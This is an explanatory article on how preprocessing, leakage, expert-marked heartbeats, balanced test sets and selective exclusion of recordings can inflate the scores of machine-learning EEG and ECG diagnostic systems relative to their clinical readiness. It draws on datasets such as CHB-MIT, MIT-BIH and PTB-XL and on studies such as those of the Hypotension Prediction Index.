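# Do heavily preprocessed benchmark datasets overstate the clinical readiness of machine-learning diagnostic systems?

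## How does a patient's recording become benchmark data?

Machine-learning diagnostic systems are programs that estimate, from a measurement of a patient's body, whether the patient has a disease or is having an event such as a seizure. Developers collect recordings that clinicians have labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program is called a model. Researchers compare models by scoring them on the same public test set, which is a curated benchmark when people have selected, cleaned and labelled its recordings. Preprocessing is everything done to a recording before the model receives it, from filtering to discarding unusable stretches.

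Recordings from a hospital ward are messier than most benchmark files. Patients move, electrodes come loose, and a condition that fills half of a test set may take up a few minutes of a week's monitoring. How well a high benchmark score reflects a system's readiness for patients therefore depends partly on how people prepared the data.

### The signals and what a model makes of them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that the beating heart produces at the skin, roughly a thousandth of a volt. A standard hospital ECG lasts about ten seconds and shows the heart from twelve electrical viewpoints, called leads. A Holter monitor, a portable recorder, captures fewer leads for a day or longer. The sharp spike in each heartbeat, the QRS complex, marks the contraction of the main pumping chambers. Some models assign a class to every beat. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*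 (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual American standard groups fifteen beat types into five classes: normal, early beats from the upper chambers, early beats from the lower chambers, fusions of a normal and an abnormal beat, and unknown. Models for twelve-lead ECGs more often give a separate probability for each diagnosis, since a patient can have more than one.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp, where the voltages are about a hundred times smaller than those of the heart. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire together and the trace shows large, rhythmic waves. A seizure detector estimates the probability of a seizure for every few seconds of signal, and further software joins the positive stretches into events with a start and an end.

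Pulse-wave sensors (photoplethysmographs), found in smartwatches and fingertip clips, shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back as each heartbeat pushes blood through. A model can use the spacing of the pulses to flag a probable irregular rhythm such as atrial fibrillation, though the sensor measures only the mechanical effect of the heartbeat, not its electrical cause. Intensive-care monitors track slower changes in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation over hours or days. Models often use this data to make forecasts, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis within the next few hours.

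### From the electrode to the file

An hour of scalp EEG from a child being monitored for seizures might include a single seizure lasting a minute. With 23 channels and 256 samples per second, the recording contains about 21 million numbers.

Much of the rest is artefact, meaning signal that comes from movement, muscle, electrodes or mains power rather than the organ under study. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the amplitude of a blink as 100 to 200 microvolts at the front of the head, compared with 5 to 20 for typical brain activity. Clenched jaws add noise from about 20 Hz upwards, sweat makes the baseline drift, and an electrode that briefly loses contact leaves a spike or a step.

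Analysts first filter the recording. A high-pass filter removes slow drift, a low-pass filter removes fast muscle noise, and a notch filter removes 50 or 60 Hz mains hum. Each can also remove real signal. Common low-pass settings are 30 or 40 Hz, but Razmara and colleagues note that the sharp discharges of epilepsy may need a bandwidth above 70 Hz, and that a 30 Hz cutoff can smear them. Analysts working offline also often run a filter forwards and then backwards over the recording to avoid shifting waves in time. A bedside device cannot do this in real time because the backward pass needs signal that has not yet arrived.

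Resampling then changes the number of samples per second, so that recordings from different machines match or the model has less to process. A sampled signal can carry only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so the analyst must filter out higher frequencies before lowering the rate, or they will appear as false lower ones. For example, *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to reduce ten seconds of ECG from 5,000 samples per lead to 512, which leaves nothing above about 26 Hz.

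An EEG voltage is the difference between two places, and re-referencing changes the second place. In an average reference, the analyst subtracts the mean of all channels from each one. The analyst has to remove any dead or noisy electrode first, because it would otherwise contaminate every channel. In a bipolar arrangement, each channel is the difference between two neighbouring electrodes. The *EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Detection Dataset (CHSZ)* derives 18 bipolar channels from 19 electrodes.

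The analyst can either subtract the remaining artefacts or cut out the seconds that contain them. The most common subtraction method, independent component analysis, splits the channels into statistically independent sources. The analyst sets the sources that look like blinks or heartbeats to zero and rebuilds the recording from the others. This preserves the recording's full length, but it can also remove brain activity that is mixed into the same source as a blink. Cutting, known as rejection, deletes the contaminated seconds from the dataset. An expert may also choose by eye which clips to keep, so that the dataset contains clear examples of seizure and of its absence but no doubtful ones.

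Next the analyst cuts the remaining recording into windows. Five-second windows divide the child's hour into 720 clips, twelve of them from the seizure. Heartbeat classifiers usually use a short piece of ECG around each QRS complex instead. Normalising puts the clips on a common scale, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that differences in amplifier settings do not look like differences between patients. Normalising each clip separately also removes the absolute size of the wave.

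There are now twelve seizure clips and 708 others. A model trained on this mixture can score well by hardly ever predicting a seizure, so researchers often balance the classes by repeating the rare clips or discarding common ones. This is reasonable in training. If they also balance the test set, its prevalence (the share of cases among the people or stretches of recording tested) no longer resembles the ward's.

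Finally, the clips are divided into a training set and a test set. A patient-level split keeps all of a patient's clips in the same set. A random-segment split assigns each clip at random, so neighbouring seconds from the same patient can end up in both sets. This affects the test score for reasons that have little to do with cleaning.

A device in clinical use can filter, resample, re-reference and normalise a new patient's signal much as the benchmark's makers did, although filters that use later parts of the signal need adjusting. It cannot balance the classes or select only the clear seizures, because both require knowing the diagnosis beforehand.

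### Four datasets

The most widely used public datasets differ greatly in how much preparation they received, and the oldest EEG collection received the most. Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues at the University of Bonn described it in *Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series* (2001). They were studying whether brain signals show signs of nonlinear dynamics, not building a seizure detector. They checked longer recordings for muscle and eye artefacts, then cut single-channel clips from them. Each clip also had to be roughly stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stayed steady throughout. They divided each clip into 16 pieces, measured how much amplitude and centre frequency varied among the pieces, and kept the clip only if the variation lay within the range of 39 artificial signals with nearly the same spectrum. This suited their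 question, but it matters for a detector because a clip in which a seizure begins halfway through would probably have been excluded.

The Bonn EEG dataset's 500 clips form five sets of 100. Two sets come from the scalps of healthy volunteers, two from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients between seizures, and one from electrodes inside the skull during seizures. Healthy and seizure clips therefore differ in electrode type as well as brain state. The 2001 paper describes a 40 Hz low-pass filter, but the files on University Hospital Bonn's *EEG Data Download* page do not have this filter applied and contain frequencies up to 85 Hz.

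The CHB-MIT recordings come from children whose epilepsy had resisted treatment. Doctors at Children's Hospital Boston took them off anti-seizure medication and monitored them for up to several days to see whether surgery might help. *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010) contains continuous files, most of them an hour long, with the beginning and end of every seizure marked. *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset* (Ali, Angelova and Karmakar, 2024) reports about 11,700 seconds of seizure and 3.4 million seconds without, or about one second of seizure for every 300 without.

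The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, the first generally available set of standard recordings for testing arrhythmia detectors, comes from Holter tapes. According to the database directory on PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, its makers used a table of random numbers to pick 23 of the 48 excerpts, which were meant to represent the waveforms and artefacts of routine use. They excluded a stretch from this group only when neither of its two signals was good enough for a human expert to analyse. They chose the other 25 because they contain rare but important arrhythmias, so Moody and Mark (2005) warn in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* against reading pooled results as estimates of how common arrhythmias are. Two cardiologists labelled every beat independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

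PTB-XL, a German collection of short hospital ECGs, is the largest of the four by number of patients. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, removed the spikes produced when the machines were switched on and off but left other noise in. A technical expert reviewed all the records and noted no problems in 77% of them; about 15% had persistent noise and 7% a drifting baseline. The current release, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, omits 38 duplicate records, which is why older papers give the size as 21,837.

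| Dataset | Origin | Size | Preparation by its makers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn EEG clips | 5 healthy volunteers and 5 epilepsy patients, Bonn | 500 single-channel clips of 23.6 seconds, about 3.3 hours in all | Selection by eye for absence of artefacts; stationarity test; average reference | Andrzejak and colleagues |
| CHB-MIT | 23 children, Boston | Over 950 hours of scalp EEG, 198 seizures | Continuous files at 256 Hz with seizure times marked | Guttag; Ali and colleagues |
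| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database | 47 adults, Boston, 1975 to 1979 | 48 two-channel ECGs of about half an hour, some 110,000 labelled beats | 0.1–100 Hz filter; sampling at 360 Hz; 23 random and 25 chosen excerpts | Moody and Mark; PhysioNet |
| PTB-XL | 18,869 patients, 1989 to 1996 | 21,799 twelve-lead ECGs of ten seconds | Trimming to ten seconds; removal of switching spikes; resampling from 400 to 500 Hz | Wagner and colleagues |

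Only the Bonn clips were heavily curated at the source. Most of the cleaning of the other three datasets happens later, when people prepare the archives for use in models. For example, *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (2024) presents a preprocessing method that yields a clean set of beats ready for classification. Ali and colleagues found that most studies using CHB-MIT kept only the 141 of 686 records that contain a seizure. Two papers that report results "on CHB-MIT" can therefore have tested their models on quite different data.

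### What the scores measure

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 clips, of which 100 contain a seizure. The prevalence is 10%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure clips | 80 | 20 |
| Other clips | 45 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true cases, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.71, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would be. The F1 score for the clips without seizures is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, here 0.84, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

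Plain accuracy, the share of all clips that the system gets right, is 93.5%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90%. Accuracy is misleading on MIT-BIH for the same reason, since normal beats make up about 83% of it, according to Silva and colleagues.

Unlike these figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not change with the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Wagner and colleagues recommend averaging it over the classes for PTB-XL, arguing that the class sizes there reflect how people collected the data, not how common the diseases are. Because AUROC is independent of the threshold, a nurse cannot tell from it how many alarms will be false.

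A detector's score also depends on whether clips or whole clinical events are counted. If a detector flags three of the twelve clips in the child's seizure, its sensitivity by clips is 25%, but event-based scoring that accepts any overlap counts the seizure as found.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal. Some systems include a signal-quality gate, a step that withholds a diagnosis when the recording appears unreadable. Their scores should be reported with their coverage, the share of recordings that get a diagnosis. A gate can noticeably reduce coverage. In a set of wearable ECGs recorded during daily life, Ibrahim and colleagues count a ten-second window as unusable if at least one second of it is unfit for analysis. About 16.5% of their test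 windows are unusable by this rule.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If *x* is the recording and *y* the diagnosis, a shift means that the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), the probability of a given recording occurring together with a given diagnosis, differs between training and use. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes. A population shift changes the mix of recordings, P(*x*), because the patients are different, for instance older. A sensor shift changes what a given disease looks like in the signal, P(*x* | *y*), because the device is different. A label shift changes how common each diagnosis is, P(*y*), as between a specialist clinic and a screening programme. A temporal shift occurs as patients and medical practice change over the years, and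 a contextual shift occurs when recording conditions change, for example from rest to exercise or surgery. These shifts tend to occur together, as when a hospital buys a new ECG machine for its geriatric ward and so changes both the patients and the sensor.

A test set from the same source as the training set does not expose a model to much of this, sometimes by design. Wagner and colleagues built the PTB-XL test fold to mirror the training data as closely as possible, so that scores would reflect the model and not differences between the training and test data. To measure the effect of such differences, researchers need an external test, on data from a hospital, device or population absent from training. With several datasets, they can run a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which they train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each.

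### Three levels of clinical readiness

Clinical readiness is evidence that a system works on the intended patients, with the intended equipment, well enough to improve care. It has three levels. At the lowest, the model is accurate on existing recordings that somebody has prepared. Benchmark scores and most external tests on archived files belong to this level.

The next step is to measure accuracy on recordings from the patients and devices the system is meant for, with the condition at its true prevalence. Unreadable stretches are either included or openly counted as ones the system declined to read. A seizure detector for children on a monitoring ward would have to process whole nights of recording, including movement and loose electrodes.

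At the highest level, clinicians act on the output and patients do better than they would have without it. Accuracy does not guarantee this. A correct seizure alarm changes little if a nurse is already at the bedside, and staff who have answered too many false alarms may be slow to answer a true one.

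## How can preparing the data raise a model's score?

A bedside device has to work on the signal as it comes, by itself, in time and without knowing the correct answer. If the device can perform a preparation step under those conditions, the step helps the model in the hospital as it did in the benchmark. Otherwise, any part of the score that came from the step disappears in use.

| Preparation step | Deployable? | Reason |
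|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter that uses only past and present samples | Yes | It runs on the signal as it arrives |
| Filter run forwards and then backwards | No | It needs samples from the future |
| Windows centred on expert-marked heartbeats | No | A person has to find each beat |
| Expert choice of clean clips | No | A person has to inspect every clip, often knowing the diagnosis |
| Balancing the classes of the test set | No | It requires the diagnosis of every clip |

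Some of these failures are forms of leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as the introduction of information about the target that should not be available. According to DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) also apply the term to a test set drawn from a different distribution than the one the researchers are making claims about. By that definition, a balanced or hand-picked test set counts as leakage even if no patient appears in both training and test data.

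In the cases below, steps that fail the test account for anywhere from a couple of points to nearly half of the score.

### Filters that use later samples

A digital filter computes each output sample as a weighted sum of input samples. De Cheveigné and Nelken (2019), in *Filters*, write it as

*y*(*t*) = *h*(0)·*x*(*t*) + *h*(1)·*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *h*(*N*)·*x*(*t* − *N*),

where *x* is the recording, *y* the filtered version and *h* the list of weights. Every input on the right comes from the present or the past, so a device can do the sum in real time. Such a filter is called causal, and its cost is delay. *Computationally efficient neural network classifiers for next generation closed loop neuromodulation therapy* (2022), a paper on implanted stimulators for epilepsy, notes that the output of its conventional filter chain always lags the signal, however fast the processor.

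Running the filter forwards and then backwards cancels the delay by adding terms such as *x*(*t* + 1) to the sum. The filtered trace then starts responding to an abrupt event slightly before it happens. If a seizure starts just after a clip ends, the clip can already contain a faint trace of it, and a system scored on how early it warns would get credit for using that trace. The effect is probably small for a detector that only has to find a seizure lasting a minute, though de Cheveigné and Nelken show that narrow passbands spread the response over a longer time. A device could also wait a few seconds and filter backwards over its stored data, but a fair test would then add the wait to its reaction time.

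Later data can also enter through training. In *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection models*, Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2023) trained a separate detector for each CHB-MIT patient. In one version, they held out a single seizure and trained on all the others, including later ones. In the other, they trained only on earlier recordings, as a device worn by a new patient would have to. Using the later seizures raised the F1 score for whole seizures by 3 to 7%. Some of that gain came from having more training data, so it cannot all be attributed to using later recordings.

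### Heartbeats that an expert has already found

A heartbeat classifier has to find a beat before it can identify its type. In MIT-BIH, the cardiologists' annotations give the position of every R peak, the tip of the QRS complex, and *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) describes centring windows on those positions as standard practice. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) uses windows that cover the last third of the interval before each peak and the first two-thirds of the interval after it, so the window lengths also depend on the annotations.

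The annotations give the model every beat, exclude bursts of noise that look like beats, and provide the correct intervals between beats. The intervals matter because an early beat is defined partly by its timing. A false detection between two normal beats splits one interval into two short ones and can make a healthy rhythm look irregular.

Kim (2026), in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, measured how much expert-marked beats raise a classifier's score. The classifier was trained on MIT-BIH and adjusts itself to each patient using the first five minutes of the recording. Kim tested it first with expert-marked beats and then with beats found by xqrs, an open-source detector. The score was the average of the F1 scores for early beats from the upper chambers and early beats from the lower chambers. The test recordings were half of MIT-BIH, two other Holter collections, INCART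 and SVDB, and Icentia11k, a collection from single-channel chest patches.

| Recordings | Beats found by the detector | Macro-F1, expert marks | Macro-F1, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, test half | 99.7% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| INCART | 98.2% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| SVDB | 99.4% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| Icentia11k chest patch | 94.1% | 48.7% | 26.1% |

On Holter recordings the loss was modest, between 1.8 and 5.7 points across all of Kim's comparisons, but on the patch the score nearly halved. In the patch recordings, the detector missed about 212,000 of 3.6 million beats and marked about 159,000 that matched no real beat. Because these recordings contained only about 50,000 early beats, labeling even a fraction of the false detections as early would greatly reduce the classifier's precision. Misplaced windows seem to matter less, since the classifier kept 97% of its patch score when Kim randomly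 shifted the expert marks by up to 25 milliseconds.

Kim ran the xqrs beat detector on the patch data without tuning it, and a manufacturer's own detector would presumably lower the score less. Still, the change was large enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. On the patch data, Kim's method beat its strongest published rival by 5.9 points with expert marks but trailed it by 0.7 points with detected beats.

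### Recordings that never reach the test

Kim's scores also leave out the 24.5% of Icentia11k beats that the annotators marked as unclassified. A patch on a patient's chest would have to handle such beats.

Researchers often leave out whole patients. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* uses 34 of the 48 MIT-BIH recordings, excluding patients with pacemakers or highly irregular signals. Excluding pacemaker patients is harmless if the eventual device carries the same restriction, because staff know who has a pacemaker. The same reasoning doesn't apply to irregular signals, because irregularity is part of what an arrhythmia detector is supposed to assess. *ECG beats classification using waveform similarity and RR interval* (2011) reports 97.52% accuracy on all the recordings tested and 98.53% without the three that gave the worst results, so dropping those three cuts the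 error rate by about 40%. When researchers report only the score on the recordings they kept, readers can still calculate limits on how much the excluded recordings could change it.

Suppose there were originally *N* true cases, and the analysts discarded a share *e* of them. The model was tested on the remaining (1 − *e*)*N* cases and detected a share Se, so it found (1 − *e*)·Se·*N* cases. Of the *eN* discarded cases, it might have found none or all. Dividing by *N* gives the limits for sensitivity over all cases:

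(1 − *e*)Se ≤ true sensitivity ≤ (1 − *e*)Se + *e*

With *e* = 0.20 and Se = 0.98, sensitivity over all cases, including the discarded ones, is between 78.4% and 98.4%. If the model would have found half of the discarded cases, sensitivity is 88.4%. The width of this range is *e* for any model. Raising Se from 98% to 99% moves both ends up by only 0.8 percentage points, so in this example the uncertainty from the discarded recordings is much larger than a typical improvement from one model to another.

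The true value's position in the range depends on why the analysts discarded the recordings. If a disk failure destroyed the files, the missing cases probably resemble the rest, and Se is a fair estimate. Discarding recordings for noise is more worrying, because noise and disease can occur together. A convulsive seizure tenses the muscles and shakes the electrodes, so a rule that removes noisy clips will remove some seizures because of the noise they cause.

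A signal-quality gate built into the device passes the deployability test because the software rejects unreadable signal itself. However, a patient who has a seizure during a rejected stretch gets no alarm. The lower limit, (1 − *e*)Se, is therefore the device's sensitivity in use, not just a worst case, unless staff check the patient whenever the signal becomes unreadable.

### Non-cases chosen to be easy

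A score can also rise when analysts keep every case but only some of the non-cases. One well-documented example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from Edwards Lifesciences used in operating theatres. It converts the arterial pressure wave into a number from 0 to 100 that is supposed to rise before hypotension, which its developers defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. They reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead.

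Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, argued that the choice of samples had inflated the index's measured performance. The developers took cases from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before a hypotensive episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. They took each non-case from the middle of a half-hour in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. A patient whose pressure stayed at 70 for an hour therefore could not supply a non-case, and any sample below 75 was a case. A model could reach a specificity (the share of non-cases that raise no alarm) of 100% by sounding an alarm at every pressure under 75.

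Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated blood pressures for cases and non-cases so that current pressure modestly predicted hypotension, then deleted the non-cases below 75. The AUROC rose markedly, and the curve took on the same lopsided shape as the one the developers had published. The simulation shows how this deletion can raise the score, but it cannot measure the size of the bias in real patients.

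Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, estimated the effect of selection using recordings from 2,022 patients. They scored the index once with the original selection and once on every readable 20-second measurement outside a hypotensive episode. Five minutes ahead, the AUROC was 0.957 with the selection and 0.923 without it; fifteen minutes ahead, it was 0.929 and 0.926. They concluded that the index remained highly useful. Five of them were employees of Edwards Lifesciences. The 0.034 gap at five minutes is not purely the effect of selection, because the original analysis uses a moment exactly five minutes before an episode, while the new one accepts an episode at any time in the next five minutes.

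In the same analysis, the selection added only a few hundredths to the index's AUROC. More damagingly for the index, the current mean pressure, which the monitor already shows, reached 0.932 on its own without the selection, slightly above the index. *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* reports the same pattern in clinical practice, where precision was 31.9% for the index's default alarm and 32.9% for a plain alarm at 72 mmHg.

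Earlier studies of the index reported very different precision. Enevoldsen and Vistisen cite 93.2% from the original validation and 12.6% from a later study, although that study used a much stricter alarm threshold. They warn against reading either figure as the chance that a monitored patient is about to become hypotensive, because the researchers in both studies fixed the proportion of cases when they assembled the samples.

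### How prevalence sets precision

The dependence of precision on that proportion follows from counting alarms. Take *N* clips with prevalence *p*, and a detector with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. There are *pN* cases, of which the detector flags Se·*pN*. There are (1 − *p*)*N* non-cases, of which it wrongly flags (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

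precision = Se·*p* / [Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)]

The formula is easier to use as a ratio. True alarms divided by false alarms equals Se/(1 − Sp), a property of the detector, multiplied by the number of cases per non-case in the test set.

Ali and colleagues cut the CHB-MIT recordings into five-second clips and obtained 1,985 with seizure and 683,433 without, a ratio of 1 to 344. On a balanced test set, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce 95 true alarms for every false one, a precision of about 99%. On the full data, the same detector would flag 1,886 seizure clips and 6,834 others, and its precision would fall to about 22%. The table adds two intermediate ratios, 1 to 6 and 1 to 20, which the systematic review *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024) found in published studies.

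| Non-seizure clips per seizure clip | Precision | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.97 | 97.0% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 0.95 | 98.4% |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0.88 | 98.8% |
| 344 | 21.6% | 0.35 | 99.0% |

Every row uses the same detector, but its accuracy rises as its precision falls sharply. On the full data, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.7% accurate.

At 720 clips an hour, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 7 false-alarm clips an hour, or more than 170 a day. Pale and colleagues mention fewer than one false alarm a day as the kind of target wearable detectors face. If every false clip counted as a separate alarm, meeting this target would require a specificity of about 99.994%. Software that joins neighbouring clips into one event lowers the count, but it remains far above the target.

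A balanced test set is also too small to measure specificity that precisely. With 1,985 non-seizure clips, a detector with 99.7% specificity makes about six false alarms and one with 99.9% makes about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the full data, the same detectors make about 2,050 and 680.

Still, the effect of balancing is easier to correct than the effect of hand-picking. If the researchers chose the non-seizure clips at random and reported sensitivity and specificity, readers can use the true prevalence to estimate precision. They can't calculate performance on clips that were discarded and never scored. Suppose the analysts had also thrown out the noisiest 2% of non-seizure clips. By the reasoning used for sensitivity, the false-alarm rate over all non-seizure clips would lie between 0.98% and 2.98%, and precision on the full CHB-MIT data between about 8% and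 22%. The range is this wide because there is so much non-seizure signal that even a small discarded share could add many false alarms.

Pale and colleagues made the comparison with an actual detector, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). It found essentially every seizure when trained and tested on a balanced subset of CHB-MIT, and 80 to 95% of them when trained and tested on all the data. However, the balanced version gave more false alarms per day. It was trained on too little ordinary brain activity, and scaling up from a small sample to a whole day magnified its errors. Because balancing affected both training and testing, the experiment does not isolate the effect of either, but it shows that a prepared dataset can make a system look better on one measure and worse on another.

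Low precision is common outside balanced tests. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) reports that the five best detectors in a recent open challenge had a precision of only 19 to 29%. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Wearable Electrocardiogram* (Dave, Dave and Moussa, 2026) cites a handheld ECG detector for atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 98%. In real use, its automatic notifications had a precision as low as 5% before clinicians reviewed them. By the formula above, a detector with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have a precision of 5% if about one recording in 930 showed the arrhythmia.

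### Scores that do not move with prevalence

Sensitivity is calculated only from the true cases, and specificity only from the non-cases, so adding more non-cases of the same kind changes neither. It also does not change AUROC, which depends only on how the cases rank against the non-cases. This makes the three measures useful for comparing models across datasets, and it is why a balanced test set can yield a fair AUROC.

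AUROC stays stable under a change in the ratio of cases to non-cases only if each group keeps the same mix of easy and difficult examples. The Hypotension Prediction Index had a higher AUROC because its developers left out the difficult non-cases, not because they changed the number of non-cases. Leaving out doubtful seizures would likewise raise a seizure detector's AUROC by removing difficult cases.

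A detector can have a high, correctly measured AUROC and still be a poor alarm, because AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. On the full CHB-MIT data, any threshold with a false-alarm rate above about 0.3% produces more false alarm clips than true ones, even if the detector finds every seizure. The thresholds at which most alarms are real therefore cover less than a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, and a model can rank clips very well overall while doing badly there. For this reason, Dave and colleagues recommend precision-recall curves, which plot precision against sensitivity, when one class is rare. Those curves change with prevalence, so they are informative only if the test set has a realistic proportion of seizures.

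*Detecting Epileptic Seizures from EEG Data using Neural Networks* (2014) lists results for eight records from individual patients. Sensitivity and specificity stayed above 98% in all eight, while precision ranged from 20% to 100%. One record had 100% sensitivity, 99.1% specificity and 22.9% precision, almost the same as the assumed detector on the full CHB-MIT data.

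## What happens when only the amount of cleaning is changed?

A device can filter a signal and remove artefacts automatically, so these steps can pass the deployability test, unlike hand-picked clips and balanced test sets. Researchers measure how these steps affect a score by training the same model on the same recordings several times and changing only the preprocessing. Light filtering usually improves EEG scores, while heavier cleaning sometimes lowers them. Filtering makes little difference to scores on curated ECG collections.

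### From raw to heavily cleaned EEG

In *The more, the better?*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2024) trained 4,800 networks to compare four automatic pipelines on public EEG recordings. Even the "raw" pipeline resampled the signal, put each channel on a common scale and mapped the channels onto a standard set of 61 electrode positions. The filtered pipeline added a 1–45 Hz band-pass filter and an average reference. The third added independent component analysis (ICA), with software that deletes components it rates as almost certainly artefact. The heaviest also replaced bad channels with estimates from their neighbours and repaired bursts of noise with artefact subspace reconstruction (ASR).

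Three of the six tasks were diagnostic: recognising Parkinson's disease, first-episode psychosis, and Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The other three were distinguishing open eyes from closed, rested volunteers from sleep-deprived ones, and imagined movements of the left fist from those of the right. Del Pup and colleagues trained four network designs on each task, 50 times per pipeline, and always tested them on people whose data were not used in training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class identified correctly, averaged across classes. Random guessing between two classes gives 50%.

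The effect of cleaning depended on the task. With EEGNet, a small network common in EEG research, median balanced accuracy for detecting Parkinson's disease was about 50% on raw signal, no better than guessing, and about 67% after ICA. For telling open eyes from closed, filtering alone raised it from about 80% to almost 100%. For classifying imagined movements, however, all four networks did better on raw or filtered signal than after ICA.

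The table gives each pipeline's average rank over the six tasks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The last column is the probability of seeing rank differences this large if the pipelines were equivalent.

| Network | Raw | Filtered | ICA | ICA and ASR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| ShallowNet | 3.33 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 0.24 |
| DeepConvNet | 3.17 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0.029 |
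| FBCNet | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.83 | 2.50 | 0.28 |

Filtering alone ranked first for every network, and raw signal ranked last or joint last. With only six tasks, the differences were statistically significant for just one network, DeepConvNet. For that network, only the filtered and raw pipelines differed by the 1.915 or more in average rank needed for significance. The study is therefore better evidence that filtering beats no filtering than that it beats heavier cleaning.

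The two ICA pipelines also cut the first and last eight seconds from most recordings, which left 2 to 6% fewer clips in five of the tasks. Their data therefore differed slightly from the other pipelines' data, but a device could make the same cut.

### Why cleaning can lower a score

Removing an artefact that is unrelated to the right answer should help, because the artefact is only noise. *Hybrid Brain–Computer Interface Techniques for Improved Classification Accuracy*, a review, describes an experiment by Hsu and colleagues in which removing eye artefacts from motor-cortex EEG raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.4% with one classifier and from 77.7% to 84.4% with another. But if an artefact appears more often with one answer than the other, a model can use it to predict the answer, and removing it lowers accuracy.

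In *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025) found that every type of artefact correction lowered model performance overall. They took laboratory EEG from 40 volunteers in seven experiments and processed each experiment in 2,592 ways, varying the filters, the reference, the correction of drift and the removal of eye and muscle artefacts. They then trained models to predict from the EEG what a volunteer had seen or done. The mechanism is the same as in diagnosis, although the task is different.

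Two of the experiments show why. In one, volunteers searched for a target on the left or right of a screen, and the model had to identify the side. People tend to glance towards a target, so the eye artefacts revealed the side, and removing them lowered accuracy markedly. In the other, the model had to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses, and removing muscle artefacts lowered accuracy.

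Cleaning can also remove brain activity along with the artefact, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge. That probably doesn't explain all of the losses, because they were so large in exactly the experiments where eye or muscle activity correlates with the answer. The cause is less clear for the imagined movements that Del Pup and colleagues studied. Volunteers may have tensed the hand they were imagining moving, or ICA may have removed some of the brain signal. A large loss of brain signal is less likely because their software deleted a component only when it assigned at least a 90% probability to one type of artefact, or at most a 10% probability to brain activity.

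On unprocessed signal, EEGNet scored well above the average pipeline in Kessler and colleagues' experiments but tied for last in Del Pup and colleagues' ranking. One probable reason is that Kessler and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each volunteer, while Del Pup and colleagues tested on new people. Differences in drift and signal size between people matter little when the model was trained on the same person's data. Diagnostic systems are usually used on new patients, so Del Pup and colleagues' result is more relevant.

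### Telling a useful artefact from a misleading one

The cause of an artefact is the best guide to whether a model should use it. Muscle activity will accompany convulsive seizures on a hospital ward just as it did in the benchmark. But if a research team recorded its patients with one amplifier and its healthy volunteers with another, the amplifier's hum is a shortcut that predicts the diagnosis only in that dataset.

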